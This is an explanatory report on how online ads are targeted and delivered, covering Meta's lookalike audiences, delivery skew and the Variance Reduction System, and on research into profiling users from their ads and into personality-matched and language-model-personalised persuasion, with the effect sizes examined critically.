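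An advertiser can use a lookalike audience without knowing what its customers have in common. This is convenient for a shop that sells unrelated products, but it could also let advertisers get around restrictions on sensitive categories. A lender could upload a list of borrowers who keep renewing expensive loans and ask for more people like them. The resulting audience might well contain an unusual number of people in financial trouble, even though nobody specified that category.

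Removing obvious categories such as gender does not eliminate demographic bias. In 2019 Meta settled a case with the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil-rights group, and changed its tools for housing and other sensitive advertisements. Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues later audited both the lookalike tool and Special Ad Audiences, the version meant for those advertisements. As Imana and colleagues recount, the audit found demographic bias in both despite the settlement. If most of an employer's existing staff are men, the people whose behaviour most resembles theirs will mostly be men too. Leaving gender out of the calculation changes that only a little, because so much of the other data correlates with gender.

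### Skewed delivery

An advertiser who targets everybody can still reach a skewed audience. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this on Facebook in *Discrimination through optimization*. They ran pairs of advertisements that differed only in the feature under study, so the advertiser's targeting could not explain a difference in who saw them. An advertisement's content and budget both changed the make-up of its audience.

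An advertising auction could skew who sees a job advertisement even when the advertiser bids the same amount for everyone. Suppose the bid is $10 and the system predicts a response from 2% of men and 1% of women. Multiplying the bid by the predicted response rate gives the advertisement a value of $0.20 for men and $0.10 for women. If a rival advertisement is worth $0.15 for everyone, the job advertisement reaches only men. The skew comes from the predictions, which the advertisement's wording or picture can change.

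Now suppose men and women are equally likely to respond, so the advertisement is worth 0.15 for everybody, but other companies bid more for women. If the strongest rival advertisement is worth 0.20 for women and 0.10 for men, the job advertisement again reaches only men, even though the predicted response is the same for both groups. A larger budget would allow a higher bid, which would reach some women. In practice, rival advertisements and predictions vary from person to person, so the job advertisement reaches more men than women rather than only men.

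Later audits found skewed delivery of job and education advertisements. Skewed delivery also means that a platform's A/B test is often not a randomised experiment.

In 2022 Meta reached a settlement with the US Department of Justice over housing advertisements and agreed to change delivery itself. Its Variance Reduction System, which Meta also applies to job and credit advertisements, compares two proportions for each group of users. One is the group's share of all the advertising that the targeted users saw in the past 30 days. The other is its share of the showings, or *impressions*, of the advertisement in question. The *variance* is half the sum of the absolute differences. If men and women each have a 50% share of the first, but the advertisement's impressions go 40% to men and 60% to women, the variance is

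½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1

Meta's settlement limits the variance between the audience eligible to see a housing advertisement and the audience that sees it. For advertisements with at least 1,000 impressions, the variance must be no more than 10% by gender in 91.7% of cases and by race in 81%. A 10% variance by gender means that a tenth of the impressions would have to move, for example from women to men, for the two audiences to match. Users report their own gender, but Meta estimates their race from surname and ZIP code.

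The system reduces variance by raising or lowering bids for individual viewers. The module that chooses the direction receives an embedding of the viewer and the latest variance figure, but not anyone's gender or race. Imana and colleagues ran paired campaigns for the same advertisement, with and without the system, and found that it reduced variance. This would be hard to explain unless the embedding carried a good deal of information about gender and race. The experiment therefore supports the idea that learned numbers can stand in for a personal characteristic that nobody entered, though it covers demographics and not personality.

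It also found that the system raised the cost of reaching each person, so a fixed budget reached fewer people. The settlement counts impressions, so the variance is zero if 100 men see an advertisement once each and one woman sees it 100 times, an extreme example from Ebadolahi (2025), *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*. Meta could also meet the targets by showing an advertisement less often to the group that was getting more of it, or by correcting only small campaigns, since an advertisement with 1,000 impressions counts as much as one with a million. These gaps in the rules do not prove that Meta exploits them, but the extra cost was measured, and it was avoidable. Imana and colleagues tried an approach based on splitting the advertiser's budget, which reached more people in every group and cost less than Meta's system.

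### What a person's advertisements reveal

Meta also removed targeting options related to health causes, religious practices, political beliefs and sexual orientation in 2022. But if ad delivery still follows such characteristics, the advertisements on a person's screen contain clues about those characteristics that anyone who can see the screen can try to interpret.

Chen, Tag and colleagues (2026), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, tested how much a language model could recover this way. They used 435,314 advertisement impressions, nearly 500 per person, from 891 Australian Facebook users who had installed a browser plugin between 2021 and 2023 and filled in a questionnaire about themselves. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash first described each advertisement in words, including its tone and any brands. For each browsing session, which averaged about seven advertisements, it then predicted six facts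 about the user and produced a written rationale. It combined the rationales from all the sessions into one profile. The model had no training examples and no access to Facebook's data.

Chen and colleagues compared the model's results with guesses based on the Australian census and a national election study, and the model did far better on several facts. But their volunteers were unusual. Only 28 of the 891 supported the Liberal–National Coalition, so the baseline that guessed the Coalition for everybody was right just 3% of the time. A stricter baseline would always guess the most common answer among the volunteers, and its score can be calculated from the demographic counts that Chen and colleagues published.

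| Fact | Model correct | Always giving the volunteers' most common answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age bracket (seven) | 41% | 21% (25 to 34) | +20 pp |
| Gender | 75% | 64% (male) | +11 pp |
| Employment | 62% | 57% (full-time) | +5 pp |
| Education | 45% | 42% (bachelor's degree) | +3 pp |
| Party preference | 40% | 37% (Labor) | +3 pp |
| Income bracket (twelve) | 9% | 16% (A$104,000 to A$155,999) | −7 pp |

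Advertisements revealed a lot about age and gender, much less about party preference, and nothing useful about exact income. The model's guesses at age were off by less than one bracket on average. Comparing the model with always guessing the volunteers' most common answer is a little harsh, because a stranger would not know those answers in advance. The comparison also hides some skill at identifying supporters of the smaller parties. The model's F1 score, averaged over the five possible answers on party, was 0.24, compared with 0.11 for guessing Labor every time.

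Six people tried the same task on 100 sessions. They were right about gender 74% of the time, compared with 76% for the best model, GPT-5. On employment, they were right 38% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 53%, though the people looked at the pictures while the models worked from written descriptions. Chen and colleagues calculate that the automated method was 223 times cheaper and 52 times faster than the human one.

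In the study's scenario, the attacker makes a browser extension, such as a coupon finder, that already needs permission to read web pages. The extension could build a profile without Facebook's help and without the user posting or clicking on anything. However, the study tested only desktop Facebook in Australia. Advertisers' targeting and Facebook's delivery both contributed to what the volunteers saw, and the study does not show how much of the information came from each.

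### What Meta runs now and what it has announced

Meta's current documents describe a much larger system than the one Ali and colleagues audited, and they mix working software with pilots and plans. A central part of the working software is the Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM), which, despite its name, mainly makes predictions. Meta trains GEM on what people do with ordinary posts and advertisements, and on facts such as their age and location (Meta, 2025). It then uses GEM to train hundreds of smaller, faster models, partly by teaching them to reproduce GEM's predictions. What a person watches on Instagram can therefore affect which advertisements they see on Facebook. Meta has also been merging its ranking models and cut their number by about 100 between 2023 and late 2025, according to PPC Land's *Meta reports 26% revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge*.

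According to Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026), the company quadrupled the computation used to train GEM in 12 months. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), the finance chief, Susan Li, credited GEM and related models with 8.3% more clicks on Facebook advertisements and 15.7% more *conversions*, the purchases or other actions that advertisers pay for. These gains are relative, so if 100 in every 10,000 people who saw an advertisement bought something before, about 116 would now. Such an increase is worth a lot to a company that earned $59.4 billion from advertising in one quarter, but the great majority of viewers still do not buy.

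Software based on language models now analyses every public Reels and Feed post on Instagram for qualities such as topic and tone, and ranking systems can use the results. Meta has also deployed a first model of a new type, the Meta Generative Recommender, in the retrieval stage, where it processes an advertisement's content and a user's preferences together instead of scoring every advertisement separately. In July 2026, Meta was still piloting the use of language models to infer users' preferences, and the pilot had raised one kind of conversion on Instagram by 1%.

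Much of the advertiser's work is now automated too. Meta's Advantage+ tools can choose the audience, divide the budget and adjust the bids. By July 2026 they were bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $75 billion a year, nearly a third of Meta's advertising revenue at that quarter's pace. In these campaigns, targeting and delivery have become hard to tell apart because Meta's software does both.

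Meta's generative AI tools can also produce the advertisements, creating different versions from a business's own material. In 2024 Meta reported that more than a million advertisers had used the tools to make over 15 million advertisements in a month. By July 2026 more than 9 million small businesses were using at least one of them. Meta designed Andromeda partly to handle the growing number of advertisements to choose from.

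When an advertisement has many versions, a personalised auction can tailor it to each user without anyone planning it. Suppose a company that sells burglar alarms has one version showing a smiling family and another showing a masked intruder. The bid is $10 for both and quality is zero, so each version's score is the bid times the predicted response rate. The system predicts that one user will respond to the family at a rate of 1.5% and to the intruder at 1%, and that another will respond at 1% and 2%. The first user sees the family, which scores 0.15 against 0.10, and the second sees the intruder, which scores 0.20 against 0.10. If the second user's history reflects a tendency to worry, the system has matched a frightening message to an anxious person without a personality test, a trait score or an instruction from the company. How often this happens depends on how much the versions differ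 in emotional tone, and the auction has little to match if the software changes only the background colour.

Meta has also introduced a tool that uses the results of past advertisements to guide the next ones, so people's responses can shape the message as well as who sees it. The company is still developing models that would rank posts and advertisements together, and recommendation systems built around language models from the start. Those recommendation systems had reached only a first research milestone by July 2026. Zuckerberg told investors that Meta's image and video generators would add a "nearly infinite universe of personalized content" to what people can already see from friends and creators. If that happens, Meta will be able to generate posts for a feed as well as choose among those that people have made.

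## When matching a message to a personality changes minds or behaviour

A burglar alarm company might show a masked intruder to anxious people and a smiling family to everyone else. This tailoring helps only if the two groups respond best to different pictures and the company can tell who belongs to which group. If the intruder picture sells more alarms to both groups, the company should show it to everyone, and even a perfectly accurate personality profile would not help it choose.

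### The gain from tailoring

The most that tailoring can add is the difference between two averages:

gain = E[max over m of τ(x, m)] − max over m of E[τ(x, m)]

Here *x* is a person's profile, *m* is one of the available messages, and τ(*x*, *m*) (τ is the Greek letter tau) is the average effect of message *m* on people with profile *x*, such as the number of percentage points by which it raises the share who buy. E is the average over the whole audience, and "max over m" means choosing the message with the largest value. To get the first term, the sender picks the best message for each profile and then averages the results over the audience. To get the second, the sender averages each message's effect over the whole audience and then picks the best message, which gives the most that a single message can achieve.

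Suppose an audience is half extraverts and half introverts, and a charity has written a sociable appeal for the extraverts and a quiet one for the introverts. Each appeal raises the donation rate by 3 percentage points among people whose type it matches and by 1 point among the others. If the charity knows everyone's type, it can send each person the matching appeal and raise the rate by 3 points. If it sends everyone the same appeal, that appeal matches only half the audience, so the rate rises by 2 points on average, whichever appeal it picks. Tailoring therefore adds 1 point.

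Real profiles contain mistakes. If the system gets a share *a* of people right, tailoring has an average effect of

3a + 1(1 − a) = 1 + 2a

The effect falls to 2.2 percentage points, a fifth of the possible gain, when accuracy is 60%. Language models have reached roughly that accuracy from Facebook posts without training for the task.

A generic appeal might move everybody by 2.5 pp, less than the right appeal but more than the wrong one. Tailoring then does better only if 1 + 2a is more than 2.5, so the system has to be right about more than 75% of people. Otherwise, the charity should send everybody the generic appeal. By the arcsine formula, 75% accuracy requires a correlation of about 0.71 between estimated and true extraversion, far above the correlations usually found for inferred traits.

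The threshold depends heavily on the invented numbers. If the generic appeal raised donations by only 2.1 pp, tailoring would need 55% accuracy to match it. If the generic appeal raised donations by 2.5 pp and the wrong appeal lowered them by 1 pp, tailoring would need 87.5% accuracy.

Tailoring can also add nothing even when some people are much easier to persuade than others. Say the sociable appeal moves extraverts by 4 pp and introverts by 2 pp, while the quiet one moves them by 3 pp and 1 pp. A charity with a small budget should target extraverts, who respond more to both appeals. But it has no reason to tailor the message, because the sociable appeal works better for both groups.

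In politics, people's responses may vary too little for tailoring to exploit. Jacobs-Harukawa (2021), in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, writes that political scientists consistently find small and uniform effects from political advertisements. If the effects were completely uniform, a campaign would lose nothing by sending everybody the same advertisement.

### Three campaigns on Facebook

*Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* reports the best-known field test of personality matching. Matz and colleagues ran three advertising campaigns that together reached over 3.5 million people. Facebook let advertisers target people by interest but not by personality trait, so the researchers used myPersonality data to find pages whose fans scored unusually high or low on one trait. For example, extraverts tended to like "Making People Laugh" and introverts tended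 to like "Stargate".

A single Like is a crude way to identify anyone's personality. Fans of the chosen extraverted pages were on average 0.54 standard deviations above the mean for extraversion, and fans of the introverted pages were 0.20 below it. If scores in each audience were normally distributed with the usual spread, about 64% of people would fall on the expected side of the midpoint between the two averages. Matz and colleagues consider their results conservative because they used only one Like per person. However, they picked pages with some of the most extreme fans, which a campaign that had to reach everybody could not do.

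The first campaign advertised a beauty retailer to British women aged 18 to 40. Designers made five advertisements for extraverts and five for introverts, and the researchers showed both sets to both audiences. The second did the same for a crossword app, using openness instead of extraversion. The third advertised a puzzle game to fans of similar games, who were introverted on average. The company's standard text began "Ready? FIRE!", while the tailored text read "Phew! Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?"

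The paper's abstract reports up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases. The table gives the absolute rates as shares of the people each advertisement reached.

| Campaign and response | Matched advertisements | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer, clicks | 0.33% | 0.33% (mismatched) | 0 pp |
| Beauty retailer, purchases | 0.015% | 0.010% (mismatched) | +0.005 pp |
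| Crossword app, clicks | 1.52% | 1.11% (mismatched) | +0.41 pp |
| Crossword app, installs | 0.66% | 0.51% (mismatched) | +0.15 pp |
| Puzzle game, clicks | 0.73% | 0.56% (standard text) | +0.17 pp |
| Puzzle game, installs | 0.37% | 0.32% (standard text) | +0.05 pp |

The 50% increase in purchases comes from 238 sales among about 1.58 million women who saw a matched advertisement and 152 among about 1.55 million who saw a mismatched one. That is roughly one extra sale for every 19,000 women. Matching could still be worthwhile for the retailer, since each sale cost about £8 in matched advertising and £10 to £16 in mismatched advertising. But the correlation between seeing a matched advertisement and buying was only about 0.002. Correlations are always small when hardly anybody buys, so this one is not directly comparable with the 0.20 typical of laboratory studies, but it is far too small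 for the advertisements to have controlled the women who saw them.

A mismatched advertisement is also a weak benchmark, because no sensible company would deliberately send introverts the extravert version. The retailer's realistic alternative was to send its better set of advertisements to everyone. The published counts allow that comparison, in purchases per 100,000 women reached:

| Advertisements | Introverted audience | Extraverted audience | Average of the two |
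|---|---|---|---|
| For introverts | 15.9 | 11.4 | 13.6 |
| For extraverts | 8.1 | 14.4 | 11.3 |
| Matched to the audience | 15.9 | 14.4 | 15.1 |

Matching produced 15.1 purchases per 100,000, against 13.6 for sending everybody the introvert advertisements. That is a gain of 1.5 purchases, or 11%, rather than the 50% in the abstract. The gain comes entirely from the extraverted audience, which made 14.4 purchases per 100,000 with the extravert advertisements and 11.4 with the introvert ones. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

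Judging by app installs, the company behind the crossword campaign should have shown everyone the low-openness advertisement instead of matching advertisements to personality. Users low in openness installed the app at a rate of 0.96% after seeing the advertisement meant for them and 0.41% after seeing the other. Users high in openness also installed it slightly more often after the low-openness advertisement, at 0.54% against 0.48%, though Matz and colleagues found that this difference was not statistically significant. Matching did help with clicks, since each group clicked more often on the advertisement meant for it, and it beat the better single advertisement by about 0.19 percentage points.

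Only the puzzle game campaign compared a tailored message with one a company was already using. But the campaign had a single audience, so the tailored text may have done better because it was a better text. Matz and colleagues report further evidence that the quality of the text was not the whole explanation.

### Whether the audiences were comparable

In a 2018 letter, Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson raised a more basic objection. Facebook's delivery software selected which members of each audience saw which advertisement, rather than assigning them at random, so the people who saw the matched versions may already have been more likely to buy.

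A made-up example shows how large this error could be. Suppose 0.020% of regular online shoppers and 0.005% of other people buy the product, whichever advertisement they see. If regular shoppers make up 60% of the people who see the matched advertisement but only 30% of those who see the mismatched one, 0.014% of the first group will buy, compared with 0.0095% of the second. The matched advertisement appears to sell almost 50% more, although its wording and pictures had no effect.

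In their *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues agreed that delivery algorithms can threaten the validity of field studies, but argued that they were unlikely to explain this pattern. The study's design gives that argument some support. If Facebook had found better customers for one set of beauty advertisements, that set should have sold more in both audiences. Instead, each set did better with the audience it was meant for. The result also held after the researchers controlled for age.

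Even so, delivery software could produce a crossover like this, because it may deliver the same advertisement differently to different audiences. If extraverts have a small but real preference for the extravert advertisement, the software could predict a higher response to it, which could help it win auctions for frequent shoppers whom other companies also want to reach. The preference would then look larger in the purchase figures than it really is.

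In the beauty campaign, matched and mismatched advertisements attracted clicks at the same rate, but about 4.6% of clicks on the matched ones led to a purchase, compared with 3.0% for the mismatched ones. It is unclear whether the matched advertisements put people in a better frame of mind to buy or whether more of the people who saw them were shoppers.

Later evidence from Meta makes the objection look stronger. Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, examined 181,890 of the company's A/B tests. They compared the audiences for each version by age, gender, activity and the 72 numbers in an embedding Meta uses to rank advertisements. In 22% of these comparisons, the two audiences differed by more than a fifth of a standard deviation. The researchers include several Meta employees and Gordon, one of the 2018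 critics.

They also checked 3,204 *Lift tests*, and only 0.16% of the comparisons in these tests showed a difference that large. In a Lift test, Meta randomly picks some users who cannot see the campaign. For those users, the auction runs as usual, but the software replaces the advertisement with the runner-up just before display. A Lift test can therefore establish that an advertisement caused sales among the people it reached. It would not fully settle the dispute over personality, though, because two advertisements in separate Lift tests can still reach different people.

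Giving both versions the same goal, budget, bidding strategy and placement reduces the problem. Burtch and colleagues found just 20 advertiser tests that met their strictest conditions, and detected no imbalance in them. Their own trial ran advertisements only in the Facebook news feed. The crossword campaign ran on Facebook, Instagram and a network of other apps and sites, which gave the software more opportunities to show each version to different viewers.

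None of this shows how unbalanced the audiences were in the campaigns that Matz and colleagues ran years earlier. Their results are good evidence that matched advertisements can sell more when Facebook delivers them, which may be all an advertiser wants to know, but weaker evidence that the match itself changed anyone's behaviour.

### Political messages

Experiments outside an advertising auction avoid this difficulty because the researchers decide who sees what. In *Using a personality-profiling algorithm to investigate political microtargeting*, Zarouali and colleagues (2022) estimated participants' extraversion from text they had written. They then showed each person a political advertisement that matched or clashed with the estimate, and in a second experiment they used emotionally charged advertisements. Matched advertisements were more persuasive, so even an algorithm's estimate of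 a trait can be accurate enough to make some difference.

This study, like Carrella and colleagues' test of political advertisements matched to openness, compared matched advertisements with mismatched ones. If a matched message beats a mismatched one, the match may have helped, the mismatch may have done harm, or both. To find out whether profiles are worth building, a campaign needs to compare matched messages with a good generic one.

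Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) made that comparison in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*. In the first phase, more than 23,000 Americans either watched one of many video advertisements about a policy or received only basic information about it. The policy was either the US Citizenship Act of 2021 (a proposed immigration law) or a universal basic income. The researchers used the results to train a model that predicted which advertisement would work best on each kind of person.

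In the second phase, more than 5,000 new participants saw either an advertisement the model picked for them, the best advertisement from the first phase, or one chosen at random, while a control group again received only basic information. The model used one to four facts about each person. According to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, tailoring by a single attribute, such as party affiliation, could be 70% more effective than showing everybody the best advertisement from the first phase. For example, if that advertisement raised support by 2 percentage points, the tailored choice would raise it by 3.4.

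Using more attributes brought no further benefit, possibly because there were too few people of each type for a model to learn what works on them. If 23,000 participants are split evenly between two policies, with 30 advertisements for each policy, about 380 people see each advertisement. Four yes-or-no attributes divide those 380 into 16 types, with about 24 people in each. With groups that small, the advertisement that seems to work best on a type may have come out ahead by chance. More data would reduce this problem, but the extra attributes may also have had little to do with which arguments people found convincing.

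The 70% figure is a best case. The benefit varied substantially between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment, which simulated a less common kind of campaign. Real campaigns would also find it harder to train the model. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that companies can see who bought their products and keep improving their targeting, while political campaigns have much less reliable information about attitudes and votes. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* found that when software wrote the messages, accurately targeted ones had no advantage over the best untargeted one.

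### What 702 experiments add up to

The average effect of *r* = 0.20 that Carrella and colleagues cite comes from *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022), a meta-analysis, or statistical summary of earlier research, covering 702 experiments with 206,482 participants. Researchers in these experiments matched messages to people's motives, including their goals, values and motives connected with personality. Reviews of messages matched to other characteristics, such as age or beliefs about risk, have mostly found average effects below 0.10.

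The size of the effect depended a lot on the comparison message. The right-hand columns convert each correlation into the share of people who would be in the upper half of the results.

| Comparison message | r | Upper half after the matched message | Upper half after the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts with the person's motives | 0.30 | 62% | 38% |
| Neutral towards them | 0.19 | 58% | 42% |
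| Generic | 0.17 | 57% | 43% |

Matched messages worked better than generic ones on average, but this advantage was much smaller than their advantage over messages that went against people's motives. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues point out that a sender may get much of the benefit just by avoiding messages that put people off, and that one well-chosen generic message might do that at far lower cost.

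The effect was 0.17 when researchers measured a characteristic directly and 0.14 when they inferred it from something else, a difference that could be due to chance. The inferred characteristics included values that researchers assumed from people's nationality or ethnic group. An algorithm's estimate of extraversion is a different kind of inference, so 0.14 is only a rough guide to the possible effect of matching messages to an automated profile.

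The results also varied widely between experiments. For most outcomes, the range in which a new study's result would probably fall extended below zero, so a particular matched message could easily do nothing or even backfire. About 64% of the experiments used students. Effects were larger for consumer products than for health, and larger in the short term. For patients and people at risk of illness, the average effect was below 0.10. The researchers found no strong sign that journals' preference for positive results had distorted the overall average, although some results were suspiciously close to the usual threshold for statistical significance.

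### The characteristics that made a difference

In these studies of personality-matched advertisements, the evidence for matching is strongest for extraversion and openness, partly because researchers chose to test those traits. Matz and colleagues picked them because Facebook Likes predict them relatively well and earlier studies of persuasion had often used them. Even for these traits, the effect differed between people high and low in the trait. Introverts bought about half as much from the beauty retailer after seeing the extravert advertisements, while extraverts reacted less strongly to a mismatch. In the crossword campaign, only people low in openness installed the app significantly more often after a matched advertisement.

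The three campaigns did not test neuroticism, the trait most relevant to a frightening advertisement for an alarm. Matz and colleagues warn that a casino could target people whose traits are associated with problem gambling, but they did not test that either. Selling someone a crossword app is unlike exploiting a compulsion, so the small effects in these campaigns do not show that targeting a vulnerability would have equally small effects. They also do not show that it would have larger ones.

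For political messages, a fact such as party affiliation may be more useful than any personality trait, and much easier to obtain. Sometimes a sender needs no profile and can match the message to the product or situation instead. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues found an average effect of 0.22 for messages matched this way, compared with 0.17 for messages matched to the person. For example, people mostly eat chocolate for pleasure, so an advertisement about its taste suits nearly everyone, while an advertisement for granola bars works better if it mentions nutrition.

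The 0.22 figure also includes experiments in which researchers prompted people to think about a motive, such as concern for family, and then showed them a message that appealed to it. A platform could try something similar by detecting what a person has just been reading or what mood they are in. Matz and colleagues suggest that mood might reveal when people are easiest to persuade, since people in a good mood tend to think less systematically and judge products more favourably. A system would have to detect such a state before it passed. Their three campaigns did not attempt this and relied instead on Likes and lasting traits.

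## Messages and conversations written for one person by language models

The beauty retailer's campaign needed ten advertisements to cover a single trait, and designers had to make each one. Covering every combination of high and low scores on the Big Five would take 2⁵ = 32 versions, and few companies would pay people to write that many. A language model can write them in minutes for almost nothing, and could even write a new one for every profile. It can also hold a conversation, so it can change the message when the person objects or mentions something useful.

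Writing more versions of a message raises the maximum benefit of tailoring, because one of them is more likely to suit a particular person. However, the sender still has to know which one, and making versions easier to write does not help with that.

Language models seem to write personality-tailored advertisements about as well as human experts do. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 400 people, using advertisements that either a model or a human expert had tailored to openness or neuroticism. People with the matching trait preferred the model's version 51.1% of the time, a statistical tie. Both versions were tailored, so the experiment did not test whether tailoring helps. In a second experiment, with 800 people, the advertisements used general principles of persuasion, such as citing an authority or pointing to what other people do.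 People preferred the model's version 59.1% of the time. The second experiment also used pictures, so the two percentages are not a fair comparison between tailored and general appeals.

### Three ways to use a profile

The simplest method is to put the person's profile in the prompt, the text that tells the model what to write. A single line naming a trait is enough to get a tailored advertisement, and more detail does not always help. In pretests for *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, ChatGPT tended to add up the traits in a fuller profile instead of combining them, so the researchers gave it only each person's most extreme trait.

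A second method is *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on selected examples. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on about 9,000 unusually persuasive conversations. About half of these came with facts about the person, such as age, party and political knowledge. A model trained this way could in principle learn which arguments persuade which people without anyone writing a rule.

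The third method adds a second model to choose among the writing model's drafts, without changing the writing model itself. Hackenburg and colleagues trained this *reward model* on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the writing model produced at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. In the personalised version, the prediction also used facts about the person.

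A profile can improve this choice only if it changes which draft ranks first. Suppose the reward model predicts that an argument about cost will move the average person by 3 points and an argument about fairness by 2.5. If one person's profile changes the predictions to 2.8 and 2.6, the system still sends the argument about cost, as it would have without the profile.

### Matched messages against mismatched ones

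Much of the evidence in favour of AI-written tailoring comes from comparing messages written for opposite types of people. In the first experiment of the 2024 series on personalised persuasion at scale, 120 people saw pairs of iPhone advertisements, one written for each end of a trait, and marked on a scale which they found more effective. For each standard deviation higher that people scored on extraversion, their ratings shifted 0.40 standard deviations towards the extravert version. The shift was 0.36 for openness and 0.29 for conscientiousness, with no reliable effect for agreeableness. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 471 people, the effects fell to 0.29 for extraversion, 0.16 for openness and 0.20 for conscientiousness. Telling people that an AI had written the advertisements for particular personalities made no significant difference.

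Seeing both versions side by side makes the contrast unusually obvious, so in a stricter experiment 320 people each rated just one iPhone advertisement and one speech about climate change. Matching still raised both ratings by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but it had no detectable effect on what people said they would pay for the phone or donate to the politician. An earlier experiment, in which 192 people saw several advertisements in turn, had found that people would pay $33 more for a phone with the extravert advertisement for each standard deviation they scored higher in extraversion. The researchers conclude from the whole series that personalised messages have more influence than non-personalised ones, though only the last experiment, with 297 people, compared them with generic advertisements.

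Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, tested whether political advertisements are more persuasive when their style matches the reader's level of openness. In two studies, 440 and 804 people in the UK rated the persuasiveness of real Facebook advertisements. The further an advertisement's style was from the reader's openness, the lower the rating, with coefficients of −0.07 and −0.08. The researchers then had language models rewrite advertisements for people high or low in openness and tested the results on about 800 people per model. The coefficient was −0.03 for ChatGPT's versions and −0.01 for the older GPT-3's, and the GPT-3 result narrowly missed statistical significance. Matching therefore had a weaker effect with the rewritten advertisements than with the real ones, though automation made the tailoring much cheaper.

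Simchon and colleagues simulated 100,000 readers to show what a small effect could do in an election. Replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match persuaded 2,490 more of them. Readers counted as persuaded if their rating of the advertisement passed the midpoint of a five-point scale, but somebody can find an advertisement for the other party well made and still vote against it. The experiments also had no separate generic message.

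### Tailored messages against generic ones

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the strongest results for personalisation. In the study, 900 people each debated either another participant or GPT-4 online for ten minutes, on questions such as whether pupils should wear school uniforms. In half the debates, the opponent could see the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation, but no personality traits.

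When GPT-4 had those facts, the odds that the person debating it would come to agree with it more were 81% higher than in debates between two people who knew nothing about each other. The often-quoted figure of 64% comes from converting this odds ratio of 1.81 to a probability (1.81/2.81). It is how often personalised GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human, excluding ties, and not the share of opponents whose minds GPT-4 changed.

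With the personal information, GPT-4's odds were 81% higher than a human's, with a plausible range of 26% to 161%. Without it, they were 22% higher, a difference that could easily be chance. The ratio of these odds suggests that the information raised GPT-4's odds by about 49%, but the evidence for that gain is thin (*p* = 0.04). Human debaters got no detectable benefit from the same information.

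Far larger experiments found a much smaller gain from personalisation. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 research covered 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model for about nine minutes on average, and rated it again. The researchers tried personalisation by prompt, fine-tuning and reward model. Across all three methods, personalisation moved the average opinion a further 0.43 points on the agreement scale, with a plausible range of 0.22 to 0.64, and no single method added more than 1 point. The average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points.

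Almost everything else that the researchers varied made a bigger difference.

| Change | Extra movement in opinion |
|---|---|
| Using personal information | +0.43 pp |
| Training the model with ten times the computing power (predicted) | +1.59 pp |
| Asking the model for facts and evidence, not just persuasion | +2.29 pp |
| Choosing among drafts with a reward model (open models) | +2.32 pp |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | +2.94 pp |
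| Using a newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | +3.50 pp |

One reason for the small gain may be that a conversation is already personal. If someone says that they oppose a new railway because it would run past their house, the model can answer that point whether or not it has been given their age and party. The 0.43 points are therefore what a stored profile adds to a conversation that already adapts to the person. In the debate experiment, the researchers limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage. Choosing the right argument from the start may have mattered more there, because the model had little room to respond or present evidence. The difference in sample size is another possible explanation, because small experiments more often produce large effects by chance.

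Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, measured donations from Americans who each had ten cents to keep or give away. They sorted the participants into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity, then showed each person six short posts from cancer charities. Some posts were generic, some suited the person's group, and some suited an opposite group, so an older, religious, right-leaning man might see a post meant for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the other half.

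In the first experiment, with 658 people, personalised posts raised no more money than generic ones. In the second, with 642 people and new human writers, each personalised post received 13.7% of the ten cents on average, compared with 11.1% for a generic post, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. These averages combine posts by GPT-4.5 with posts by the human writers, who this time had written for their own group and could win a bonus.

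### How to measure the gain

According to Caffier and colleagues, Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz argued in 2024 that language models can persuade effectively because they can tailor content to a person's demographic profile or personality. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts had found that tailored messages had no advantage over the best untargeted message, and they doubted that tailoring adds much. Whether it does depends heavily on what a researcher counts as a gain.

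The measured effect of personalisation can depend on what the personalised messages are compared with. In Caffier and colleagues' second experiment, people rated the persuasiveness of GPT-4.5's personalised posts at 4.93 out of 7, its generic posts at 4.94 and its falsely personalised posts at 4.55. Comparing the personalised posts only with the falsely personalised ones would show a gain of 0.38 points from personalisation, but comparing them with the generic posts shows no gain. These ratings suggest that a badly wrong profile can reduce persuasiveness more than a correct one increases it, though real profiling errors would rarely reverse every fact about a person at once.

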